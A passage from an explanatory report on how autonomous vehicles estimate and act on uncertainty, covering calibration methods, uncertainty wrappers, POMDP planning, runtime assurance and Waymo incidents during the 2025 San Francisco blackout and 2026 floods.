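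Changing the training may also help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption. The test used small standard photographs with artificial damage, so we don't yet know whether the method would keep its advantage on a street at night.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A correction could adapt if the car could measure how unusual its current input is. Beemelmanns and colleagues derive such a measure from a vector of 256 numbers, called features, that their detectors compute for each possible object before assigning it a label and a position. After training, the researchers collect the vectors of correctly detected objects and fit a model of how densely these fill the space of possible vectors. The denser the region where a new object's vector falls, the more training objects that object resembles.

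Beemelmanns and colleagues then let this density d adjust the temperature for each object:

T(object) = T · (1 + γ tanh(s·d))

The constants γ and s determine how far and how quickly the temperature can change. With a base T of 1.5 and a maximum increase of 50%, a very unfamiliar shape gets a temperature of 2.25. A raw score of 4 then gives a confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.94. The same density also adjusts the stated uncertainty about an object's position and size. In tests with one camera-based and one lidar-based detector, the method beat fixed corrections on both familiar and altered data.

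Other methods check for changes in the inputs as a whole. Fraunhofer IESE's *Using statistical distance measures for evaluating scope compliance at runtime* describes a way to test whether the component's inputs during operation still fit the context it was trained for.

However, an input's familiarity is a poor guide to whether its label is correct. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be unfamiliar and still get the right label. The more dangerous error is to rate a strange object as familiar. The density model uses only the features the network has learned to compute, so if those features look ordinary for a strange object, the density will be high.

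### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, has developed the "uncertainty wrapper", which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019. The wrapper treats the network as a black box, without modifying it, and estimates its error rate from the conditions in which the network is working.

One part of the wrapper checks whether the component is being used where it should be, for instance by comparing the car's GPS position with the intended area. Another part assesses the quality of the input from data such as a rain sensor's reading or the distance to the pedestrian. A decision tree, a sequence of simple questions such as "is the pedestrian more than 15 m away?", sorts past cases into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then run a fresh, representative set of cases through the tree, count the errors in each group, and use these counts to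 calculate an upper bound on each group's true error rate, typically at a confidence level of 99.99 per cent.

The bound depends heavily on the amount of data. For a group of n independent cases without a single error, the standard binomial bound is

u = 1 − 0.0001^(1/n)

which gives 8.8 per cent for 100 cases, 0.92 per cent for 1,000 and 0.09 per cent for 10,000. A rare condition therefore gets a high bound even if the network has never failed in it. Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, show how the output might look for a speed-limit sign, with possible bounds of 0.2, 1.7 and 100 per cent. The last of these amounts to no assurance at all.

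Gerber and colleagues tested the wrapper on pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, with weather sampled from ten years of German records. They used about 400,000 cases to calibrate the bounds and about 400,000 others to evaluate them. They measured performance with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct result), so lower is better. The decision tree scored 0.122 and hardly ever understated the risk. Giving every case the overall error rate would have scored 0.203.

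The reason for the study was that the tree's estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 m away. A random forest, which averages many trees, softened the jumps and scored slightly better at 0.119, but about half of that score came from overconfidence. Overconfidence seems a worse problem than the jumps for a safety function.

The calibration and evaluation cases used the same simulator and weather records, so these results don't show how well the bounds hold in new conditions. A binomial bound also assumes independent trials, but successive pictures of one crossing are nearly identical. Groß (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used such sequences in traffic-sign recognition. Combining successive predictions improved accuracy, and adding information about the sequence improved the uncertainty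 estimates.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, found that wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single predictions. For sets of possible labels, combining wrappers with conformal prediction best maintained coverage within different kinds of cases. Plain conformal prediction failed to do this in the fog example.

### Estimates for each situation

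Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar idea to the subjective logic described in the previous section. CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion about the detector for each, with its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and colleagues tried it with a recent YOLO detector on 10,000 pictures from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. These are their results for people:

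| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector finds 65 per cent of people overall, but the best estimate for fog at dawn is 25 per cent, so a car that relied on the overall figure would overestimate the detector's recall in those conditions. The fog estimate is based on 22 people, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 44 per cent. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result as a case where recall looks adequate but more testing is needed. That judgement is too lenient, because even the top of the interval is far below the clear-weather figure, so the 22 cases are already good evidence of a weakness.

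Weighting each situation by how often it occurs gives the same overall recall as the simple count, 0.653. But the uncertainty is 21 times as large, because this method counts the uncertainty of thinly tested situations separately instead of pooling them with the rest.

The estimates depend on knowing which situation the car is in. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possibilities. If the estimated chance of rain is 80 per cent when the detector fails, CUBICS records 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry weather. Systematic mistakes in identifying the situation do more damage, especially where data are scarce. By the formula in the previous section, misclassifying 1 per cent of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn would raise the expected recall for fog at dawn from 0.25 to about 0.5.

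Engineers cannot keep adding conditions until every situation is uniform, because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations, and most would have few cases or none. A missed person also counts the same whether she is a few metres from the bumper or far away, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines driving conditions with an uncertainty estimate from inside the network. Its example is automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car parks itself. The hazard is a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object. A fault tree traces this hazard back to conditions the car can measure, such as fog, rain, lighting and its own speed. Each condition has numerical limits. Heavy rain, for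 example, begins at 0.77 cm an hour.

They then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network and add nodes for how well the training data cover the relevant scenes, how much the results of dropout sampling vary, and how adequate the tests were. While the car is moving, the network uses sensor data on current conditions to calculate a confidence value for the object detector. If it starts to rain, this value can fall even when the dropout samples still agree. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because samples that agree can all contain the same error.

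Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, with a script that changed the weather during the drive. The demonstration shows that the calculation can run in a control loop, but they did not measure whether the confidence values matched how often the detector was right. Experts supply the initial probabilities. The method measures data coverage by dividing the number of relevant scenes by the total number of scenes, so 500 copies of one picture would count as much as 500 different ones.

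The ODD limits learned from simulation also need checking. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another, with the same limits on light, fog and sun, allows speeds above about 57 km/h if rainfall is below a certain value. At 60 km/h in light rain, both rules apply and contradict each other.

### When one network does everything

All these methods have been tested on answers that someone can mark as right or wrong, such as a label or a position. An end-to-end driving model, a single network that maps sensor data directly to steering and speed or to a path for the next few seconds, may not produce such answers. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) is organized around separate stages for sensing and planning, and mentions end-to-end control in a footnote as an exception, citing an experimental Nvidia system. If such a network drives past the van too fast, it may not have produced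 a "pedestrian" score that a monitor could check.

Engineers can still train five such networks and compare their plans, but disagreement becomes harder to interpret. Suppose three plans pass an obstacle by moving 1 m to the left and two by moving 1.5 m to the right. All five plans may be safe, yet the spread is large and the average path goes straight into the obstacle. The networks can also agree on an unsafe plan. If none of them learned to react to unlit pedestrians, all five will agree on a path that hits one.

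Conformal prediction needs only an output and an error score, so it could be applied to a planned path. The obvious score is the distance from the path a human driver took in the same scene. The guarantee would then cover how closely the network imitates a driver, which is only loosely related to safety, because a difference of 1 m may be harmless on a wide road but fatal beside the van. A wrapper has the same problem, since someone must first decide which plans count as errors.

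One partial solution is to train the network to output detected objects alongside the path. Engineers could calibrate those detections in the usual way. They would still have to show that the path depends on the detections, because a network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still output a path as if she weren't there.

Feature density looks easier to transfer because it needs only the network's internal vectors. But Beemelmanns and colleagues tested it on object detectors, and a vector that produces a steering command may combine information about the pedestrian with information about the road, the weather and the car's own speed. *When and How Severely* sets noise limits for a learned planner without estimating what the network recognised, but someone has to choose the disturbances beforehand. Developers who build an end-to-end model without intermediate outputs therefore lose the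 quantities that most of the evidence for runtime estimates relies on.

### What the designers and the data both left out

Suppose a detector with no label for kangaroos meets one on a clear, dry afternoon. Softmax divides all the probability among the labels on the list, so "kangaroo" gets none. The members of an ensemble may disagree, or they may all classify the animal as a pedestrian. A conformal set could include every label the network has and still not contain the right one. A wrapper might put the animal in the group with the lowest error rate because the light is good and the road is dry. Herd and colleagues concede that the overall estimate from CUBICS does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or conceived.

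A detector of unfamiliar inputs has the best chance of raising an alarm about an input nobody anticipated, and it may well do so, but it is hard to say how often. Engineers can test it only on inputs they have already thought of. If it flagged 950 of a thousand pictures of kangaroos, that 95 per cent rate would apply to the next surprise only if the network's features made that surprise look as strange as a kangaroo, and nobody can check this before the surprise occurs.

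## How should a system act when it is unsure?

Suppose a car's software estimates a 0.08 per cent chance that someone is about to step out from behind a parked van. The car still has to choose between driving on and braking, and the better choice depends on how bad the consequences of each would be if it were wrong. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) calls this a tactical decision, which falls between strategic decisions, such as choosing a route, and operational ones, such as how hard to brake. Skilled human drivers make tactical decisions from experience, for instance by expecting a pedestrian behind a stopped bus, but a car needs an explicit method.

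### Acting on a belief

The standard method starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S that the world can be in, a set of actions A, and three further parts. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action, with costs as negative rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In every state, the best policy chooses the action that attains the maximum in

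V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. V(s), the value of a state, is therefore the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

An MDP requires the state to be known, but beside the van it isn't. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations O and a function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The robot then plans with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states, instead of with the states themselves, as *An On-Line POMDP Solver for Continuous Observation Spaces* (2020) explains. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a street much like the one with the van. The hidden state in its model includes whether a pedestrian is behind the obstacle (1 or 0), her position and speed,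 and how close the car must come before she starts to move.

After each action and observation, the car updates its belief b by Bayes' rule. *pomdp_py* (2020), a paper about a software library for such problems, gives the exact formula:

b′(s′) = η · Z(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum predicts what the action will lead to, Z corrects the prediction using the new observation, and η rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the belief as a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, which means the car can discard its old sensor readings once it has updated the belief, but only if T and Z are correct.

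### The pedestrian behind the van

The simplest useful version of the problem has two states (someone is about to step out, or nobody is) and two actions (brake or drive on). Suppose braking has a loss of 1, for the delay and the jolt, a collision has a loss of 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that someone is about to step out, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p, so the car should brake whenever p is above 0.001. With a prior probability of 0.0008, the expected loss from driving on is 0.8, less than the loss of 1 from braking, so the car drives on.

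Then the camera reports a faint shape at the edge of the van. Suppose it reports 90 per cent of real pedestrians, and also gives a false report 1 per cent of the time when nobody is there. Bayes' rule gives

P(person | report) = (0.9 × 0.0008) / (0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.01 × 0.9992) ≈ 0.067

The chance that the report is true is still only about 6.7 per cent, but that is 67 times the threshold, so the car should brake.

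A second report would raise the probability to about 87 per cent if its errors were independent of those in the first. Successive pictures are usually so alike that their errors are not independent, and a planner that counts them as separate evidence soon overestimates the probability.

The threshold depends only on the two costs, which someone has to choose. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that people define cost functions to encode their preferences, including ethical ones, and that the system evaluates these functions on its internal model of the world. The costs also vary with the scene. With a lorry close behind, hard braking might cost 100, which would raise the threshold to 10 per cent, and the faint report would no longer justify braking hard.

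### Why planners approximate

A real street has far more than two states. The exact update compares every earlier state with every later one, so with 10,000 states it can take 100 million multiplications. Planning is even harder, because the car must decide now what it would do after each thing it might observe. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 plans for two decisions in a row, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four.

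*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) calls this growth the curse of history. It adds that exact planning is PSPACE-complete, a result that applies to plans with a fixed number of steps. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, for which nobody knows a fast general method. *Belief-State Engine* notes that with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

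Planners therefore compute approximations. Point-based methods compute the value of acting only for a representative set of beliefs that the car might reach. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current belief and tries promising actions more often. Both need a model of T and Z, or at least a simulator. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, credits sampling-based solvers with making POMDPs practical for many robots since the early 2000s, although their plans are not optimal.

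Sampling can miss unlikely dangers. Suppose a planner represents its belief by 1,000 samples, each with or without a pedestrian. If the prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.0008, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the samples contains one. The planner would then rate driving on as perfectly safe, and the camera's faint detection wouldn't change that, because Bayes' rule would be multiplying a probability of zero. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on planning around hidden road users, makes the same general criticism of sampling-based solvers. To avoid this problem, engineers can force some samples to include a pedestrian and give them a correspondingly small weight.

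### Slowing down to look

The car has a third option. It can slow a little and move over, so that its camera reaches more of the area behind the van while there is still room to stop. Suppose this costs 0.1 and gives one reading with the same error rates as before. The car brakes if the camera reports someone and drives on otherwise. The expected cost is

0.1 + P(report) × 1 + P(person, no report) × 1,000 = 0.1 + 0.011 + 0.08 ≈ 0.19

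compared with 0.8 for driving on without a look and 1 for braking. The 0.08 comes from the one pedestrian in ten that the camera misses.

The value of information is the amount by which an observation lowers the expected loss, not counting any loss from making the observation itself. Here it is 0.8 − 0.09 = 0.71, so looking is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.71 to the expected loss. Looking is valuable only because it can change what the car does. If the car would brake whatever the camera showed, looking would be worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removed.

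With these losses, looking has the lowest expected loss for any prior between about 0.00012 and 0.0088. A POMDP planner can select looking without a special rule, because its model includes the effect of each action on later observations. Some planners also account explicitly for the benefit of looking. According to *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026), Hubmann and colleagues include future visibility in a POMDP planner, and Gilhuly and colleagues optimise a car's path for both safety and the information it gains.

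When a car's view is poor, another vehicle may have a better one. In *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, Saidi (2023) considers four vehicles at an intersection, each at a different distance and angle from a pedestrian. They could all adopt the report of the best-placed vehicle, but they would then also adopt its mistakes. Under majority voting, three badly placed vehicles can outvote the one with a clear view. Saidi regards the choice of rule for combining reports as an open question.

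### Four decision rules

Suppose the engineers no longer have a single number for the prior and know only that it lies between 0.0002, on a quiet street, and 0.004, outside a school at closing time. Quiet streets are much more common, so the average is still 0.0008. If the car can only drive on or brake, a planner that uses the average drives on, because the expected loss is 0.8, compared with 1 for braking. A planner that guards against the worst case brakes, because the expected loss from driving on rises to 4 at the top of the range. The two planners differ because the engineers know that quiet streets are common. If they considered every value in the range equally likely, the average would be 0.0021 and both planners would brake.

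A system can choose by rules other than minimising the expected cost. It can limit the probability of harm, here to 1 in 10,000, and take the action with the lowest expected cost within that limit. It can minimise the average cost of the worst outcomes, here the worst 1 per cent, which is known as the conditional value at risk. Or it can calculate each action's expected cost under every model in a set, here every prior in the range, and choose the action whose highest expected cost is lowest.

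| Rule | Drive on | Slow and look | Brake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1 | look |
| Probability of harm (limit 0.0001) | 0.0008 | 0.00008 | 0 | look |
| Average of the worst 1 per cent | 80 | 9.1 | 1 | brake |
| Worst case over the range | 4 | 0.51 | 1 | look |

Minimizing expected cost accounts for aleatory uncertainty, but it accounts for epistemic uncertainty only by averaging over it. A system therefore makes the same decision whether engineers have measured a prior of 0.0008 precisely or the true value could be five times as high.

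The limit on harm also deals with aleatory uncertainty, but it states the tolerated risk explicitly, while expected cost leaves it implicit in the figure of 1,000. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposed planning within a risk bound as one level of a driving system, alongside perception and the prediction of other people's intentions. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) adds a probabilistic constraint to a planner that represents its belief by samples and searches a tree of possible futures. The constraint is only as reliable as the probability estimates it uses. Outside the school, slowing to look leaves a collision probability of 0.0004, four times the limit.

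The average of the worst outcomes also concerns aleatory uncertainty, but it gives weight only to bad luck. It is sensitive to the share of outcomes counted as the worst. At 1 per cent the car brakes, but at 20 per cent the score for looking falls to 0.55 and the car looks instead. A company would probably find it hard to justify one share over the other to a regulator.

Only the worst-case rule is designed for epistemic uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys planning methods for problems in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and shows how to extend the usual solution methods to them. The chosen action then depends on the set. If the engineers widened the range to 0.01 as a precaution, the worst case for looking would rise to 1.1 and the car would brake at every parked van.

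A limit on harm that the car must meet even at the pessimistic end of the range probably suits a safety case best, because a reviewer can dispute the limit and the range separately. To meet the limit outside the school, the car would have to brake or have a camera that misses at most one pedestrian in 40. No rule covers ontological uncertainty, because a hazard missing from the model has no probability to average or limit.

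### Choosing the likeliest state

Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a network's uncertainty estimate in a driving decision. Their example is platooning, in which a follower vehicle keeps a safe distance from a leader. A network trained on about 39,000 pictures of German traffic signs reads the speed limit. To measure the network's uncertainty, they ran it several times with dropout and trained an extra output to estimate the noise in the data. They added the two estimates and converted the total into a probability that the reading is correct.

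A Bayesian network combines this probability with speeds, distances and the quality of detection to calculate how likely the vehicle is to be in each of six states, each linked to an action. In one state all is well and the vehicle keeps driving. In another it is driving too fast and is far too close, so it brakes to a stop. In a third it cannot verify its speed limit or distance, so it switches to adaptive cruise control.

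In four test cases the speed limit was certain, and the system slowed or braked as intended. In four others the speed and distance were safe, and only the trust in the speed limit varied. The vehicle kept driving when that trust was 100 or 70 per cent and switched to cruise control when it was 40 per cent or zero. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the method leads to safe decisions, but they tested it on eight constructed cases and generated all the inputs artificially except the speed-limit evidence.

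The decision rule is also flawed because it selects the most probable state and ignores how bad a mistake would be. When the speed limit is 70 per cent likely to be right, continuing is the better choice only if driving by a wrong limit is less than about 3.3 times as bad as switching to cruise control. The rule would be dangerous in the pedestrian example. After the faint report, an empty street is still the most probable state, at 93 per cent, so the car would drive on, with an expected loss of 67. Gautam and colleagues suggest choosing the more safety-critical state when two are about equally likely, but that doesn't apply here because the probabilities are 7 and 93 per cent.

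Adding the two uncertainties together also loses information about whether the car should look again. Another picture of the sign may fix a noise problem, but it won't help a network that never learned to read that sign.

### Planning for people the car cannot see

Some driving software stops accounting for road users once its sensors can no longer detect them. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) gives an example in which another vehicle completely hides a moving road user. SparseDrive, an existing end-to-end planner, dropped the road user once the sensors lost contact, and its planned path crossed the one the road user took. BeyondSight kept a hypothesis that the road user was still there and left more room. Papais et al. also evaluated 600 scenes in which hidden road users approached within 12 m of the planned path over four seconds, and found persistent hypotheses most useful where the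 hidden road user still mattered to the plan. This is a form of belief updating inside a learned system, but it helps less with a pedestrian who was already behind a van when the car arrived.

A planner must allow for road users it has never detected. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* does this for vehicles by searching for paths a hidden vehicle could take that are legal and consistent with everything the car has observed. For each path, it works out the car's best response and scores that response by comfort and by whether the car reaches its destination. It then reports the path for which the car's best response scores lowest. This gives engineers a specific scene to inspect, which is easier to discuss than a probability. Considering only legal paths is a weakness, because a hidden vehicle may be speeding.

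Always assuming the worst makes a car slow. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* therefore combines predictions about hidden road users with contingency planning and a safety filter that verifies the planned path. Of the recent proposals, this one is closest to what a careful driver does beside a van. In contingency planning, the car commits only to the next short stretch and keeps several continuations ready, such as one for an empty street and one for a pedestrian stepping out. It can keep a reasonable speed as long as the emergency continuation would still work.

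### Runtime assurance

All these planners are so complex that it is difficult to prove them safe. With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove everything about them. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller does the normal work while a simple checker monitors it. If the checker detects a safety risk, it hands control to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified thoroughly. The standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to assure by the usual methods.

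The checker must act while the fallback can still work. Suppose the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs a distance in metres of

d = 0.5v + v²/10

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the stopping distance is 15 m. If someone could step out 8 m ahead, the fallback works only up to about 6.8 m/s (24 km/h), so the checker overrides any command that would take the car past that speed. This limit doesn't depend on how likely a pedestrian is to step out. The engineers have to verify the checker, the brakes and a short formula, which is far less work than verifying a neural network.

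The result still depends on assumptions. On wet leaves the car might brake at only 2.5 m/s², and it would then need 25 m to stop from 36 km/h. The 8 m also comes from perception, so a checker that receives a wrong position for the van can approve a dangerous speed. Torfah (2025) works on monitors that estimate the risk of a collision from uncertain sensor data. These monitors can account for such errors, but they need their own probabilistic models, which engineers must also verify.

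An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to level off or fly to a landing site. A car can stop almost anywhere, so stopping can seem like the right fallback whenever the car is unsure.

### The cost of caution

In the worked example, when the car brakes for a faint report, nobody is there in 93 of every 100 cases. A car that passes 200 vans a day would make about two needless stops a day, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would make about 2,000. Each needless stop annoys the passengers and creates some risk of a rear-end collision. Raising the threshold for braking would reduce these stops, but the car would also ignore some real pedestrians.

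Stopping can also be dangerous if it leaves the car somewhere like a railway crossing or the front of a fire station. But moving out of the way isn't always safer. In 2023, after a collision, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it and dragged her. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, but here the car's model of the situation was wrong.

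### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and intersections with their hazard lights on.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed. The staff answer without taking control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the delays on a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog.

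Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative, meeting with the state regulator in early January, admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) said in a filing that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

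A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can build up. Suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If a blackout raises requests to 1,200 an hour, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to request help will wait half an hour for an answer. The staff had enough spare capacity for cars that need help independently of one another, but a power cut makes them all need help at the same time, much as low sun dazzles two cameras at once.

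Waymo's explanation is plausible and fits the timing, since the company reports few problems in the first hours and a sharp deterioration around 5 p.m. But outsiders can't check it properly because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how many remote operators it has per car or how long the disabled cars blocked traffic, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The count of 1,593 stops doesn't show whether the explanation is right either, because it includes stops in ordinary congestion. The same summary mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

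The company's account doesn't explain everything in the city's records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2.20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. This was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably didn't cause it. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new trips but doesn't remove cars already blocking an intersection.

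One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how the mayor texted the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four such incidents. SFMTA warns that its count is probably too low because its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxis.

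Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair to the individual cars, which waited as Waymo had designed them to, but it understates the fault in the design. Asking for confirmation delays the car to get more information, which is worthwhile when the answer takes a few seconds. When the answer takes half an hour in the middle of an intersection, the car also holds up traffic and perhaps an ambulance. The cars kept waiting even though waiting had become more harmful. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. It suggested that such gridlock may be hard to clear if each car and its remote assistance are treated as independent of the rest of the fleet.

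Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would shorten the queue, but a company would have to pay them to wait for rare emergencies. Waymo's remedies mainly reduce the number of requests. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark an area as blacked out to give its cars more context.

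Marking the area makes sense under Bayes' rule. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that the software recognises every dark signal but also reports one working signal in 1,000 as dark. A report of a dark signal is about as likely to be false as true, so it is reasonable for the car to ask for confirmation. If 90 per cent of the signals in an area are dark, a report based on the same camera evidence is almost certainly right, so the car no longer needs to ask.

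Caution about water has proved just as hard to get right. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. That November, its cars blocked flooded San Francisco intersections, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced another pause a few days later, before the forecast storms arrived. Pausing early is a fallback for the whole fleet that lets the cars reach their depots while the roads are still passable, but nobody in the area can get a ride, even on streets that never flood.

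## Where do the models and real operation part?

Pausing a robotaxi service before a storm also relies on a model, in this case of when and where streets flood. Engineers use models like this before release and while the cars drive. Some of their errors appear only in use, and the repair needed depends on the kind of error.

### How a model goes wrong in use

Engineers deliberately simplify their models. A basic simulation of lidar sends laser pulses through clear air and calculates the echoes from solid surfaces. On a wet motorway, spray from the lorry ahead can also return echoes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveys 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones, including one that modelled this spray and calibrated the model against measurements. Leaving out the spray does no harm when simulating a dry road,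 but would make a simulation of driving in the rain misleading.

A model can also have the right structure but a wrong number in it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave identical steering commands to a small laboratory car and its digital twin, a simulated copy. In left turns the real car followed a circle with a radius of 1.79 m, while the twin's radius was 0.81 m smaller, an error of 45 per cent. In right turns the error was only 0.16 m. The researchers suspect that the twin's calibration had relied on right turns. A separate value for each side would probably fix most of the error, but setting those values requires measuring the real car's left turns too.

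Better numbers don't help if the model leaves out a kind of object or event. Volvo's detector had this problem with kangaroos. Similarly, a flood warning that depends on rainfall forecasts will miss a burst water main that floods a street on a sunny day.

Sometimes a system does what its specification requires, but not what the people who wrote the specification wanted. Burton and McDermid call this the semantic gap, which they define as the gap between intended and specified functionality that arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more varied than the explicit specification. For example, a requirement might tell a car to stop when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. The requirement is meant to let the fire engine through, but a car that stops in the only open lane meets the requirement and blocks the fire engine. Burton and McDermid attribute the gap partly to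 unpredictable surroundings and complex systems, and partly to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver knows what the rule is for and will break it when necessary, so nobody had to write down its purpose or its exceptions.

A model that was right at release can become wrong later, which engineers call drift. Roadworks are a common cause. In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they failed to recognise them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). How often a situation occurs can also drift. In the earlier low-sun example, the design was well within its limit if the car met a pedestrian in low sun once every 10,000 km. If a new school raised that to once every 2,000 km, the same car and software would pose twice the permitted risk. Burton and McDermid add that society's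 tolerance of risk can change too, so a safety case may stop being valid even if the streets stay the same.

An autonomous system can change how the people around it behave. In the example of the parked van, the car drove on because the chance of someone stepping out was 0.0008, just below the braking threshold of 0.001. Suppose local people learn that robotaxis always stop, and some begin to step out more readily. If the chance rises to 0.0012 and the car can only brake or drive on, it should now brake at every such van, and more people will learn that robotaxis stop. This example is invented, but it shows why recordings made before release, when pedestrians were dealing with human drivers, can't establish how people will behave around robotaxis.

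### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo told the US road safety regulator that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo described the defect as one where, on faster roads, its cars might slow for such water but not stop. It recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

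The published form doesn't give a cause. Presumably, the decision software treated slowing down as an adequate response to possible flooding on a fast road. The engineers may have worried that a sudden stop would cause a rear-end collision, or that shiny wet tarmac would trigger too many false alarms.

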